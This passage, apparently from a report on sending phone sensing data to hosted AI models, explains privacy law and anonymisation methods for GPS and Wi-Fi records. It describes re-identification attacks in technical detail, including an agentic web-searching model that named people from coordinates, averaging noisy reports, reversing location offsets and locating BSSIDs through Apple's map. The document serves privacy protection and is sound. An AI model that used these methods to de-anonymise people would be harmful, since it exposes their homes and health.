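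The Court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data are personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the identities. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the protective measures nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The risk of identification does not have to be zero, because the Court accepts that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

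The Court found for the EDPS because the SRB had not met its duty to tell people which organisations would receive their data. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the test is whether that organisation can identify the person. The SRB could, so it should have named Deloitte in its privacy statement whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

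The judgment interprets a regulation for EU bodies, but the Court said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers hospitals and companies, defines personal data in essentially the same way and must be interpreted the same way. If a clinic in Lyon sent the original version of u07's log to a model provider, the code would do little to hide the user's identity, because someone could check "Marchetti Family" and the coordinates beside it against other sources. The log would probably be personal data for the provider too.

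The stripped log might not be personal data for the model provider, but the clinic's copy would remain personal data. When collecting the data, the clinic would have to tell patients that a model provider, or at least that kind of company, would receive it. If the provider passed the log to another company that could identify u07, the log would count as personal data for that transfer.

### A US rule that ignores de-identification

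Unlike HIPAA, a US Department of Justice rule covers health and location data even after identifiers have been removed. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and limits certain countries' access to Americans' data. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guidance page from the university medical campus CU Anschutz, lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

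*Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines location data as precise if they place a person or device within 1,000 metres. Its definition of health data includes vital signs and logs of exercise habits. The rule applies once a data set covers more than 1,000 US devices for precise location, or more than 10,000 people for health data, counting everything sent to the same recipient over 12 months. If a set combines the two, the lower threshold applies. The rule applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

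The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) cites an investigation in which *WIRED* journalists bought phone location data from a US broker and found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted it to cover only health data that identify a person. The department refused because the countries the rule targets may be able to re-identify people in the remaining data. HHS, by contrast, tells hospitals that they need not presume every recipient has that ability.

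Another commenter argued that medical spending does not reveal a diagnosis. The department answered that a payment at a particular place, such as a dialysis centre, can reveal one. The same reasoning would apply to line 2 of u07's log.

The rule affects a hospital's choice of hosted model if the provider is headquartered in one of those countries or organised under its laws, or is a foreign company at least half owned by such firms. Paying for the model is a vendor agreement, which the rule defines to include cloud services. The hospital may go ahead only if it meets security requirements set by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the rule's other conditions for such deals. If it substitutes its own controls, the deal is prohibited.

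Suppose a hospital network sends a Chinese provider the Safe Harbor version of a day's log for 11,000 patients. HIPAA does not restrict this, but the Justice Department rule does apply. The ZIP area is too coarse to count as precise location, but the heart rates are health data, and 11,000 patients is above the rule's threshold for health data. If the log had kept the original coordinates, the rule would have applied at slightly more than 1,000 phones. The GLOSS and PULSE studies were far too small to reach either threshold.

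The rule exempts some transactions, including those that a federal grant covers. A grant that pays for a lab's equipment, however, would not exempt a separate contract with a Chinese model provider. A Chinese-owned subsidiary that exists solely under US law counts as a US person, and the rule treats it like a foreign company only if the Attorney General designates it. The subsidiary could still break the rule by giving its parent company access to the data.

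The rule depends on who gets access, so a hospital that runs a Chinese company's model on its own computers and sends nothing back to the developer would not trigger it.

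## Replacing coordinates with kinds of place

A lab can also send the kind of place someone visited instead of the coordinates. "Supermarket, 40 minutes" does not reveal which supermarket or city it was, but a model can still use it to describe a person's day. Replacing an exact value with a broader category that keeps some of its meaning is called semantic generalisation. Adding noise to coordinates, by contrast, leaves a less accurate position in the record.

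Phan and Le (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in GPS-based Daily Stress Recognition*, measured how well replacing coordinates with kinds of place hides people and how much it worsens predictions of their stress. They posted the study in November 2025 and later added a second data set.

### From a coordinate to one of seven groups

The first data set, StudentLife, came from the phones of 48 students at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which logged a GPS position every 20 minutes over a ten-week term. The processing had four steps:

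1. A server that the researchers ran themselves looked up each coordinate in a downloaded copy of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. It returned the type of place there, such as "dormitory" or "cafe". The students' positions produced 103 types.
2. The researchers gave the names of those types to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted Google model, and asked it to put each one into one of seven groups: home, school, shop, workplace, recreation, travel and others.
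3. They saved the answers as a fixed table. From then on, their own computer could turn "dormitory" into "home" without calling Gemini.
4. Their software added up the time each student spent in each group per day, with separate totals for 6 am to 6 pm and for the night.

Google therefore received a list of words without coordinates, times or student codes. AWARE Narrator, by contrast, writes street addresses into the text that researchers send to a model.

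Phan and Le also sorted the 103 types by hand, and Gemini agreed with them on 94, or 91.3%. Four of the nine disagreements were over places the researchers considered recreational, such as hotels and picnic tables. Another was over "clinic", which Gemini put under "others" and the researchers put under "workplace".

A lookup in Nominatim, a search program that runs on OpenStreetMap data, returns the type of place along with its full address and coordinates, according to the program's *Place Output* documentation. A script that passed the whole reply to a hosted model would send the address and coordinates too.

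A new type of place can also cause a leak. When a student visits a type of place that is not in the table, Phan and Le suggest asking the language model to sort it at that moment. Google would then learn that someone in the study had probably just visited that kind of place, and a type that had not come up before is likely to be unusual. A lab could avoid this by having the model sort a full list of OpenStreetMap types before the study starts.

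### Guessing whose day it is

To test the privacy of the result, Phan and Le imagined an intruder who has copied the database and wants to know which student each day of data belongs to. The intruder already knows the student for 80%, 50% or 20% of the data, depending on the test. A classifier learns each student's habits from those labelled days, then guesses which student produced each remaining day. With 48 students, a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

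Phan and Le compared three descriptions of a day. The coordinate statistics were the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and interquartile range of the day's latitudes and longitudes. The full version had 54 features, including class schedules, deadlines and how often the student returned to the same address. The private version kept 40 of them, 38 about time spent in the seven groups, plus the day of the week and the week of term. They dropped the return visits because a student with, for example, a job at one campus office and a regular volunteering shift would have a recognisable pattern.

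The second data set, GeoLife, had much finer GPS records, with a position every one to five seconds or every ten metres. The researchers used data from 83 people in Beijing who had more than 18 hours of data a day on more than five days. With 83 people, a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. GeoLife has no class schedules, so the researchers tested only descriptions made from GPS.

The table gives the share of days for which the intruder's first guess was right.

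| Data set | Description of each day | 80% labelled | 50% labelled | 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | Coordinate statistics | 73% | 69% | 57% |
| StudentLife | Full version | 41% | 30% | 19% |
| StudentLife | Private version | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| GeoLife | Unsorted place types | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| GeoLife | Coordinate statistics | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| GeoLife | Twelve groups | 52% | 50% | 40% |
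| GeoLife | Seven groups | 47% | 45% | 36% |

On StudentLife, the private version cut the intruder's success to between a quarter and a third of what the coordinate statistics allowed, which was still 7 to 12 times better than chance. To have a 90% chance of including the right student, an intruder with 20% of the data would need to list about 35 of the 48 students using the private version, about 10 using coordinate statistics, and about 43 if picking at random.

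Some of the remaining identifying information came from ordinary routine. Phan and Le measured how much each feature revealed about a student's identity. The private version leaves out the most revealing feature, the class schedule, but keeps eight of the ten most revealing, including several measures of time spent at home.

The GeoLife figures for seven groups look worse, even though the crowd was larger. They fall to 25%, 26% and 15% if each person counts equally, regardless of how many days of data they contributed. So the intruder did best on people with a lot of data, and the risk for a typical person was closer to the StudentLife result.

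### Why detailed labels identified people better than coordinates

It seems odd that place types could identify someone more reliably than GPS coordinates. Anyone with the coordinates and a map can work out the place types, so the coordinates must contain at least as much information.

This is because the intruder with "raw GPS" had only five statistics summarising each day, not the coordinates themselves. Two people who live on the same street and work in the same district will have similar averages and ranges. A trip across the city also changes several of the five statistics at once, so one person's Monday may not look much like their Tuesday.

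With the unsorted types, the intruder had a separate entry for each kind of place, and many kinds are rare. The Dartmouth list includes "audiologist", "veterinary", "pottery" and "golf_course". Someone who spends an hour a week at a pottery studio might be the only person in the study who does.

Mistakes in the labels may also help the intruder. Nominatim returns the details of the closest suitable object on the map, even when the person is somewhere else. The Dartmouth list includes "manhole", "flagpole" and "fire_alarm_box", which are presumably wrong labels for where people spent their time. If a manhole happens to be the nearest object to a student's bed, the record could show a long stay at a manhole night after night. For an intruder who has seen that student's data before, this would be almost as useful as an address. Phan and Le did not test this explanation, but it is consistent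 with a result of 99%.

The 99% figure is therefore a better guide to what full GPS records reveal than the 63% in the row for coordinate statistics. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015), an earlier study of GeoLife, similarly reports that 89.5% of the samples drawn from GeoLife traces matched only one person's trace.

The protection came from sorting place types into a few large groups, which matters for labs that want to copy the method. Turning coordinates into place types did not protect anyone by itself. Going from seven groups to twelve raised the intruder's success rate by only four or five percentage points, but going from twelve groups to unsorted types roughly doubled it. A lab with a hosted model may be tempted to skip the sorting because the model can interpret specific types such as "audiologist".

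### What the stress predictions lost

The students had rated their stress each day, and Phan and Le trained models to predict whether a day was stressful. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted stressful days that were stressful with the share of stressful days that the model found. The private version scored 64% and the full version 65%.

Both versions had already replaced coordinates with groups, so that small loss came from dropping class schedules, deadlines and return visits. The closest comparison with actual coordinates is an earlier neural network that used only GPS and scored 58%. The private version scored higher, so there is no sign here that coordinates would have helped.

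Neither version predicted stress very well. The private version was right on 67% of days when the researchers split the data at random, and on 56% in stricter ten-fold cross-validation. On students the model had never seen, the two versions had F1 scores of 70% and 71%. Phan and Le call these scores statistically indistinguishable because their spreads overlap. But results varied by about 15 points from one student to the next, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

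The private version had an F1 of 60% using only the time spent in each group, and adding the day of the week and the week of term raised it by four points. HIPAA's Safe Harbor route allows no dates more specific than the year, so a hospital relying on it would probably lose those four points.

Broad groups can also mislead people interpreting the results. Students who were not stressed spent about an hour a day at a "workplace" during a typical study week, while stressed students were rarely at one. Phan and Le suggest that work gave students company. But their workplace group also includes hairdressers, post offices, chemists and car repair shops, so students may have spent some of that hour on errands. Phan and Le acknowledge a similar problem with coffee shops, where a person might be eating, working or meeting friends.

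### Who would have labelled days

The intruder in these tests needs days already labelled with names, from the same people and in the same format. A thief who steals one database would not normally have them, but a university knows its students' timetables, and a model provider may have something similar if a lab keeps using the same participant codes. Suppose a lab sends a month of daily summaries under "u07" and then switches to random codes. Someone who can read the stored prompts could train a model on the first month and guess which later summaries belong to u07. This would not reveal the participant's name, but it would link the summaries that the random codes were meant to keep separate.

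The tests were also small, and picking one person out of a larger group should be harder. How much harder depends on the detail in the data. *Expanding the attack surface* (Tournier and de Montjoye, 2022) reports a similar attack on phone company records of 500,000 people, which showed the antenna a phone had used for each call or text. The attacker used five weeks of records about one person to search for that person in an earlier ten-week period, and the first guess was right 79% of the time. Accuracy fell by just under one percentage point for each week added between the two periods, and it fell slowly as the number of people grew.

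They also tried shopping data with no locations in it. Knowing what a customer usually bought was enough to find that customer among 85,000 others 65% of the time. That supports the finding about unsorted place types, because the kinds of shops people visit and the kinds of groceries they buy reveal similar things about them. It is weaker evidence about the seven groups, because in a crowd of 500,000, thousands of students must divide their days between home and school in much the same way. With those groups, the intruder's accuracy would probably fall much faster as the crowd grew.

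Place groups help most against an attacker who has no labelled days and must find a name elsewhere. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) simulated three weeks of positions around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. They gave the coordinates to a system that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could search the web. The system took the place where a phone spent its nights as home, looked up the address, checked a national register to see how many households the building had, and searched directories and company websites for a resident who worked at the right place. It named 18 of the 43 people correctly and one wrongly. On average, it took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 per person.

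Every step of the attack after the first needs an address, and a record that contains only "home, 11 hours; workplace, 8 hours" has none to look up. Place groups would therefore have blocked this attack, at least until the attacker obtained labelled days or another clue, such as a surname in a Wi-Fi name.

Neither of these attacks used the order in which people visit kinds of place, which Phan and Le list as a gap in their work. Their private version keeps only daily totals. A hosted model needs the order of events to explain a stressful Monday evening, so a lab would have to send more information than Phan and Le tested.

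The order of visits can identify people by itself. In *Quantifying Privacy Loss of Human Mobility Graph Topology*, Manousakas, Mascolo and colleagues (2018) studied about 1,500 phones, tracked for an average of 430 days. They reduced each record to a network of the person's ten most visited places and the movements between them, with all locations and times removed. Of these networks, 93% were unique, and all were unique when they included fifteen places. They could also match networks from different periods better than chance, though not reliably.

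Those networks had a separate point for each place, so the person's gym and café were two different points. If a lab sends "recreation" for both, the network shrinks to seven points at most and reveals less. Numbering them "recreation 1" and "recreation 2" so the model can tell them apart restores much of what made the networks unique.

Phan and Le used existing recordings and did not run the system on anyone's phone. A live study would have to handle missing positions and new places, and keep the full address out of log files.

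### u07's morning at the clinic

Suppose u07's phone also recorded GPS positions on 10 March that put u07 at the Larkmoor clinic from 07:25 to 11:35. The result depends on how far the clinic's software goes in replacing those coordinates with a kind of place.

| What the clinic sends for the visit | What a stranger could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | Which clinic it was and, after looking it up, the likely illness |
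| "Dialysis" | The likely illness, without looking anything up |
| "Health & Public Services", one of the twelve groups | That u07 visited a health or public service |
| "Others", Gemini's group for "clinic" | That u07 spent four hours somewhere |
| "Workplace", the researchers' group for "clinic" | That u07 spent the morning at work, which is wrong |

The lookup could realistically return "dialysis". OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:healthcare=dialysis* describes a label that volunteers can attach to this kind of clinic. If they had also labelled Larkmoor as an ordinary clinic, the server might return "clinic" instead. The wiki also describes labels for hospices and for counselling, which covers addiction centres.

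A place label such as "dialysis clinic" is itself health information. The definition of *Health Information* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers information that a healthcare provider creates or receives and that relates to someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. A dialysis visit in the clinic's own record easily fits. The label also identifies the kind of place more directly than a street address does, because the reader does not have to look up what is there.

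Safe Harbor still lets the clinic keep the label, so the label's safety depends on the rest of the data. If u07's surname stays in a Wi-Fi name, or someone links the day's data to an earlier day's, the label immediately reveals the kidney disease.

Using the seven groups removes the word "dialysis" from the record but may not hide the treatment. People who have dialysis at a clinic usually go three times a week for about four hours. The private version keeps the day of the week, so u07's record would show four hours of "others" every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. A nurse would recognise that pattern, and a language model might too.

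Replacing coordinates with kinds of place also makes the nurse's question harder to answer. A model given only "others" can't tell a dialysis morning from four hours in a car park. The label for the 12:05 stop could even be misleading. If the nearest object on the map was a bench, the stop would be labelled "recreation", because both Gemini and the researchers put benches in that group. It would look like an enjoyable break when u07 was actually too tired to go home.

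To avoid this, the clinic's software could replace "dialysis" with "event A" in both the log and the nurse's question before sending them. The model could then compare u07's tiredness after event A with u07's tiredness on other days, and the clinic's computer would put the real word back into the answer. Without the word "dialysis", the model could not point out that tiredness is common after the treatment, but the nurse already knows that.

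## Shifting and blurring coordinates

Some researchers keep a participant's coordinates but alter them, so that other people can still measure distances and see where the participant spent time. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave other researchers access to phone and Fitbit data from 282 people at one South Korean university. They collected the data in three waves of about four weeks each, one a year from 2020 to 2022, during which participants reported their mood and stress 53,139 times. For each participant, the researchers chose one random number and added it to every longitude in that person's record. A lab could make the same change to a log before putting it in a prompt.

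### One offset for a whole record

Adding the same amount to every longitude moves the whole track east or west without changing its size or shape, like turning a globe on its axis. Shifting every latitude by the same amount would distort the track, because a degree of longitude covers less ground nearer the poles. That may be why the researchers did not shift latitude.

If u07's clinic added 154.1 to every longitude, the position in Pioneer Courthouse Square would become 45.51892, 31.42075, which is in the Black Sea. A model could still work out from the shifted log that u07 went to three places that day and how far apart they were, but it could not look any of them up on a map.

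The latitude stays exactly as the phone recorded it, so someone who knows that u07 lives in Portland only has to search along one east-west line through the city. Line 1 of the log already suggests that u07 lives in one of two Marchetti households, and unless both are at the same latitude, u07's night-time latitude shows which. EmoPhone's location files also list altitude and speed, and every record has a time stamp in milliseconds. The time stamps alone would make the data fail Safe Harbor.

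A fixed offset also fails once someone recognises a single place. Swanlund and Schuurman (2025), in *MaskMyPy*, an overview of such methods with software for testing them, warn that if all points move by the same amount, identifying a few can expose the rest. EmoPhone gives each participant a different offset, which limits the damage to one person. But all the participants came from the same university, and anyone can look up its longitude. If a participant's busiest weekday location is at the latitude of the campus, an attacker could subtract the campus's real longitude from the shifted one to get the offset, then remove it from the whole record to find the participant's home.

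This is an inference from how the offset works, and Zhang, Park and colleagues report no test of it. It might fail for some participants, who may rarely have gone to campus because the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### A new rotation every day

Jurek, Calder and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Data Processing Pipeline for Mobile-Phone Tracking Data*, removed more. They worked with data from a study of 1,405 adolescents in the area around Columbus, Ohio, whose phones recorded a position every 30 seconds for a week. For each person and each day, the researchers did the following:

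1. They averaged all the day's positions to find its centre.
2. They replaced each latitude and longitude with a distance in kilometres from that centre.
3. They averaged the positions within each minute.
4. They rotated the whole day by a random angle.

This removes the latitude and the compass directions. Distances, angles between places and the time of day remain. The main drawback is that the same place has different coordinates on different days. Someone reading u07's log could see a four-hour stay on Tuesday and another on Thursday, but couldn't tell directly whether they were at the same clinic.

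A patient reader could probably match some of the days anyway. If a teenager's home and school are 3.4 kilometres apart, two long stays 3.4 kilometres apart will appear on every school day. Someone who knows where both places are, such as a classmate, can use those two points to undo the shift and the rotation, and could then see where else the teenager went that day.

### Matching a track to a map

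An attacker who doesn't know any of the places would have to find where the track fits on a map. The closest experiments use cars. In *CANTraj*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used logs of speed and steering angle, which contain no coordinates, to try to work out where each car had gone.

Their most accurate program starts from a known position and calculates distance from the car's speed and direction from its steering. At each junction it tries every road the car could have taken, then keeps the 200 candidate routes that fit best. On the main test set it recovered 88% of five-minute routes when given the direction the car was facing at the start, and 81% without it. A route counted as recovered if at least 80% of it lay within 50 metres of the program's answer.

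Most of the accuracy came from the road map. Without it, positions calculated from speed and steering alone had a median error of 921 metres over five minutes. The shape of a rotated GPS track doesn't drift like this, so in that respect the Columbus data would be more useful to an attacker than a car's log.

However, all the successful methods were given the car's starting point. Two others were given only a 5 km by 5 km square containing it, and they recovered almost no routes. That is weak evidence that such searches are hard, because about three-quarters of the routes left the square, so those methods could not have recovered them. Nobody in this experiment tried to locate a rotated day within a whole city.

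I would guess it depends on the day, and the rest of this paragraph is also inference. A long drive with many turns might fit only one part of the Columbus road network, while a walk to school and back would fit hundreds. The one-minute averages would also hide some turns, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute.

A crowd is easier to locate than one person. *YJMob100K* describes a public data set of 100,000 phone users in Japan. The publishers rounded positions to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours, and did not disclose the city or the dates. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (2024) inferred the city by comparing the areas where people were active with a map.

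Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, then recovered the grid's position and the dates. They compared the density of activity with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying eight combinations of flips and quarter turns for each. Nagoya matched best, and they moved the grid in small steps until the fit stopped improving. To find the dates, they looked for weekdays on which people moved as they would on a day off. They found five, including a Tuesday, which matched the Japanese holiday calendar only if the data started on 15 September 2019. With that start date, the quietest day in residential areas was the day Typhoon Hagibis made landfall.

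The attack worked because the coordinates of all 100,000 people were on the same grid. EmoPhone gives each person a separate offset and the Columbus study gives each day a separate rotation, so an attacker could not simply combine everyone's coordinates to get a map of the city.

### How many points single someone out

An attacker needs very few real places and times to single someone out. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million phone users, which gave the nearest antenna and the hour. When they picked four place-and-time points at random from a person's record, no one else's record contained all four for 95% of people.

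They also made the data coarser and found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution:

uniqueness ∝ (how many times coarser)^(−1/10)

Making the data ten times coarser would therefore reduce uniqueness to about 79% of its original value, from 95% to about 75%. Halving uniqueness would require data about 1,000 times coarser, if the formula held that far.

Researchers later disagreed about whether people are harder to single out in much larger data sets. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in data on about 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) replied that his method gives the lowest possible estimate because it treats every record as either unique or identical to exactly one other. They tested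 it on real phone records, where two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people. From that sample, El Emam's method predicts that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the actual figure was about 70%.

The result for 60 million people had to come from a statistical model, which estimated that four points would uniquely identify 93% of them. The paper also proves a lower bound of 22%, assuming that people's records are independent. The 93% is less certain than the results for a million people, but the 1% estimate looks clearly wrong.

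| Source | People | Detail of the data | Points known | Share singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Montjoye and colleagues | 1.5 million | Nearest antenna, one hour | 4 | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues, measured | 1 million | About 1 square kilometre, one hour | 2 | 69% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues, measured | 1 million | About 1 square kilometre, one hour | 4 | 98% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues, modelled | 60 million | About 1 square kilometre, one hour | 4 | 93% |
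| Mishra and colleagues | 100,000 | 500-metre squares, half an hour | 2 | 97% |

*Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that a lower share of phone users in Shenzhen, nearly 75%, could be re-identified from four location points, and more points raised this only to about 80%. Only 37% of the Shenzhen users called frequently, compared with 80% in the United States, so many of their records contained few locations to match. Phones that log their position every minute produce records without these gaps.

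Locations can sometimes identify people even without times. Mishra and colleagues found that 68% of the people in the Japanese data had a unique combination of home and work squares. Adding one more place that each person often visited raised this to 91%.

To name someone, an attacker still needs to learn the points from another source, such as tagged posts, receipts or having seen the person. For u07, a colleague who knows about two appointments might know enough.

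### Noise with a mathematical guarantee

Another approach is to add random noise to each position. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) sets out a formal way to do this, using the example of someone in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants without telling the search company exactly where they are.

Their definition compares two possible true positions, x and x′, that are a distance d apart. For any area Z in which the reported position might fall, it requires that

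P(report in Z, if the person is at x) ≤ e^(εd) × P(report in Z, if the person is at x′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. Suppose ε is ln 4 per 200 metres. For two places 200 metres apart, e^(εd) is 4, so any given report is at most four times as likely from one as from the other. If an attacker thought u07 was equally likely to be at the Larkmoor clinic or at a library 200 metres away, one report could make them at most 80% sure of either. For places 100 metres apart the factor is 2, and at a kilometre it is 1,024. The reader of the report may learn which part of the city u07 was in, but not which building.

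To meet this definition, the software draws a random point from a planar Laplace distribution, which is highest at the true position and falls away exponentially in every direction. At distance r from the true position, its density is

(ε² / 2π) × e^(−εr)

The software picks a random direction and then a random distance. The chance that the distance is r or less is 1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr), and the average distance is 2/ε. With ε at ln 4 per 200 metres, the average is about 290 metres. Three-quarters of reported positions fall within 390 metres of the true position and 95% within 690 metres.

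The definition limits what the reported position adds to an attacker's knowledge, but the attacker may already know a lot. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that a person is at an airport, so a noisy position that reveals the city also reveals the airport. Similarly, if a nurse's question mentions dialysis and the city's dialysis clinics are several kilometres apart, one noisy position could reveal which clinic u07 attends.

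### The same home on a hundred nights

The protection weakens every time the software reports the same place with fresh noise. Andrés and colleagues show that n independent reports, each protected at level ε, together guarantee only nε, where a larger value means weaker protection. After 100 reports, the guarantee in the example above drops from ln 4 per 200 metres to ln 4 per 2 metres.

An attacker can exploit this by averaging the reports. Along each axis (north-south and east-west), the noise has a standard deviation of √3/ε, or about 250 metres. If a study reports u07's home once a night for 100 nights, averaging divides that by 10, so the result will typically be within about 25 metres of the true location on each axis. That probably narrows the location to a handful of houses. A phone that reports every minute sends 480 reports during eight hours at home, and their average is off by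 about 11 metres per axis after a single night.

Fresh noise also inflates the distance travelled. Two noisy reports from the same spot are on average about 425 metres apart, so a phone lying on a bedside table for those eight hours would appear to travel about 200 kilometres. If the nurse asked a model how active u07 had been, the model would need information about the noise to avoid an absurd answer.

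One remedy is to draw the noise once for each place and store the result. Every night at home then gets the same false position, so averaging reveals nothing more. This has several costs:

- The software has to recognise that u07 is at home before it adds noise. If GPS drift makes one home look like two places, the attacker gets two samples instead of one.
- The lab has to keep a table of real and false positions, which is as sensitive as the list that links participant codes to names.
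- The false position becomes a label for the home, so it would link requests sent under different random codes, just as a repeated Wi-Fi name would.
- Positions on the way home still get fresh noise, and over many journeys their averages could trace the route to the door.

Another remedy is to fix a total privacy budget and divide it among the reports. To keep the original protection over 100 nights, each report can use only a hundredth of ε, so the average displacement rises from 290 metres to about 29 kilometres, enough to move a home in Portland out of the city. The lab could average the reports too, but the result would still be off by about 2.5 kilometres on each axis. Alternatively, the lab could use the whole budget on the first few nights and then stop reporting the home.

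Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2015), in *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy*, suggest drawing a fence around places the person visits often. The method treats all points inside the fence as the same point, so an attacker who collects enough reports can find the fence but not the home inside it. The protection depends on what else is inside. A fence 300 metres wide might contain hundreds of flats in central Portland but a single farmhouse in eastern Oregon. Ordinary planar Laplace noise has the same weakness, because it shifts locations equally far on average in a city and in the countryside. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues therefore also adjust the noise to how many people or places are nearby.

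Strong protection requires a large shift in position, even for a single report. The critique *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (2017) calculates that making places within 100 metres of each other almost impossible to tell apart, with ε at 0.01 per 100 metres, would put the reported position an average of 20 kilometres from the true one.

Noise on individual positions does little to hide a pattern that many people share. When Mishra and colleagues added noise with a radius of one kilometre to the Japanese data, Nagoya was still the best match.

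### Rounding and random displacement

Rounding is simpler than adding noise. Rounding u07's coordinates to two decimal places gives 45.52, -122.68, which represents a rectangle of about 1.1 by 0.8 kilometres. The same position always gives the same result, so there is no noise to average away. If u07's home is close to the line between two rectangles, though, small GPS errors will make the log switch between them, and a reader can infer that the home is near the line.

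Rounding also preserves the pattern of movement. The 97% figure for two points in the Japanese data comes from positions the publishers had already rounded to 500 metres.

Public health researchers more often move points at random, usually so they can publish a map with one dot per patient. They call this geographic masking or geomasking. *Street masking* cites earlier work in which researchers traced the dots on published maps back to real homes. The basic method moves each dot to a random spot within a set distance, such as 250 metres. Some dots will barely move, so "donut" masking adds a minimum distance. Other versions move the dot to a nearby address or along the street network, partly to keep dots from landing in the sea.

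The usual way to test a mask is to count how many other addresses are closer to the moved point than the real address is. When Swanlund and Schuurman moved a set of invented points by between 20 and 200 metres, 80% met a threshold of five. They also found that results can vary widely between runs of the same mask, so a lab should test a mask many times before trusting it.

These methods suit a patient who appears on the map once. A phone log records the same home many times, and if the software moves it afresh each time, an attacker can again average the results to find it. With random moves of up to 250 metres, averaging 100 reports would place the home to within about 12 metres per axis. Even without averaging, the attacker can rule out most of the area, because the home must be within 250 metres of every report.

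Moving points can also change a study's results. *Ensuring Confidentiality of Geocoded Health Data* describes a test on 541 lung cancer deaths in Franklin County, Ohio. As the researchers moved the addresses further, their analysis of where the deaths clustered became less accurate.

Harris and Delcher (2024), in *Geospatial Imprecision With Constraints for Precision Public Health*, measured what happens when researchers use a person's location to look up how poor the neighbourhood is. They moved points by up to 1,000 metres in two sets of data and compared poverty rates before and after:

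| Data | Records | Records whose poverty rate changed | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-style records from several states | 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 7.3 percentage points |
| Deaths in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago | 58,102 | 53.1% | 8.3 percentage points |

Results were worse in Chicago because its census areas are smaller, so a move of the same length is more likely to cross a boundary. Even moves of up to 100 metres changed the rate for 7.8% of the Cook County records. The displacement also created false clusters of suicides, one of them extending into Lake Michigan, and made a real cluster disappear.

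Harris and Delcher address this by redrawing each point until it falls in its original census tract, which usually has 1,200 to 8,000 residents. Analyses that count people by tract then give exactly the same results, but distances between points are still wrong. Anyone who knows the method also knows that the tract is correct.

A lab that sends data to a hosted model can avoid much of this by looking things up before it alters the coordinates. Its own computer can find the poverty rate for the true position and send only that. The lab should round the rate, because a figure like 17.3% might match only one tract in the city. The software also has to look up the kind of place from the true position. If it moved u07's midday stop by 290 metres first, the stop could land on a bar instead of the square, and the model might tell the nurse that u07 went drinking after dialysis.

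## Wi-Fi names, hardware addresses and IP addresses

If u07's clinic deleted the coordinates in line 4, a reader could still use the Wi-Fi networks in lines 1 and 2 to work out where u07 had been. An access point, the box that broadcasts a network, usually stays in one building for a long time, and several organisations keep maps of access points.

A Wi-Fi network has a name that people choose, the SSID, such as "Marchetti Family", and a BSSID, the 48-bit hardware address that the access point broadcasts with the name. Sensing apps may log either or both. Choube and colleagues list "WiFi name and SSID" among the details that GLOSS stores every minute. Those terms mean the same thing, so Choube and colleagues may have meant the BSSID by one of them.

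### From a hardware address to a building

Apple and Google map access points so that phones can find their position without GPS, which drains the battery. Phones that already know their location report it along with the BSSIDs they detect. Another phone can then send the BSSIDs it detects and get its position back.

Rye and Levin (2024), in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, found that anyone could query Apple's map. Apple asked for no account or payment and did not check that the person asking was anywhere near the access point. For each address it knew, it returned a position accurate to within metres, plus the positions of up to 400 other access points nearby. The two researchers, from the University of Maryland, used this to build a world map of their own:

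1. The first half of a BSSID usually identifies the manufacturer. They took the public list of 34,322 blocks of addresses assigned to manufacturers, and added the variant of each block that access points use for extra networks.
2. They made up 16,384 random addresses in each block, about 1.1 billion in total, and sent them to Apple.
3. Apple knew 2.8 million of them, or 0.25%.
4. The neighbours that Apple sent back with those brought the total to 491 million access points.

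At their rate of about 3,000 addresses a second, this takes a little over four days. They collected more than two billion over a year. Someone whose log contains a BSSID needs only one request.

An old log reveals a location nearly as well as a new one. Rye and Levin checked 10 million access points every day for a month, and only 0.06% moved more than a kilometre. Apple's map stopped recognising about 8% of them, but other maps may keep older records. WiGLE, a public map that volunteers build by travelling around with Wi-Fi receivers, has records going back 20 years. Rye and Levin also looked up 59,822 recent WiGLE entries in Apple's map. It contained 90% of them, and 98% of those were within a kilometre of WiGLE's position.

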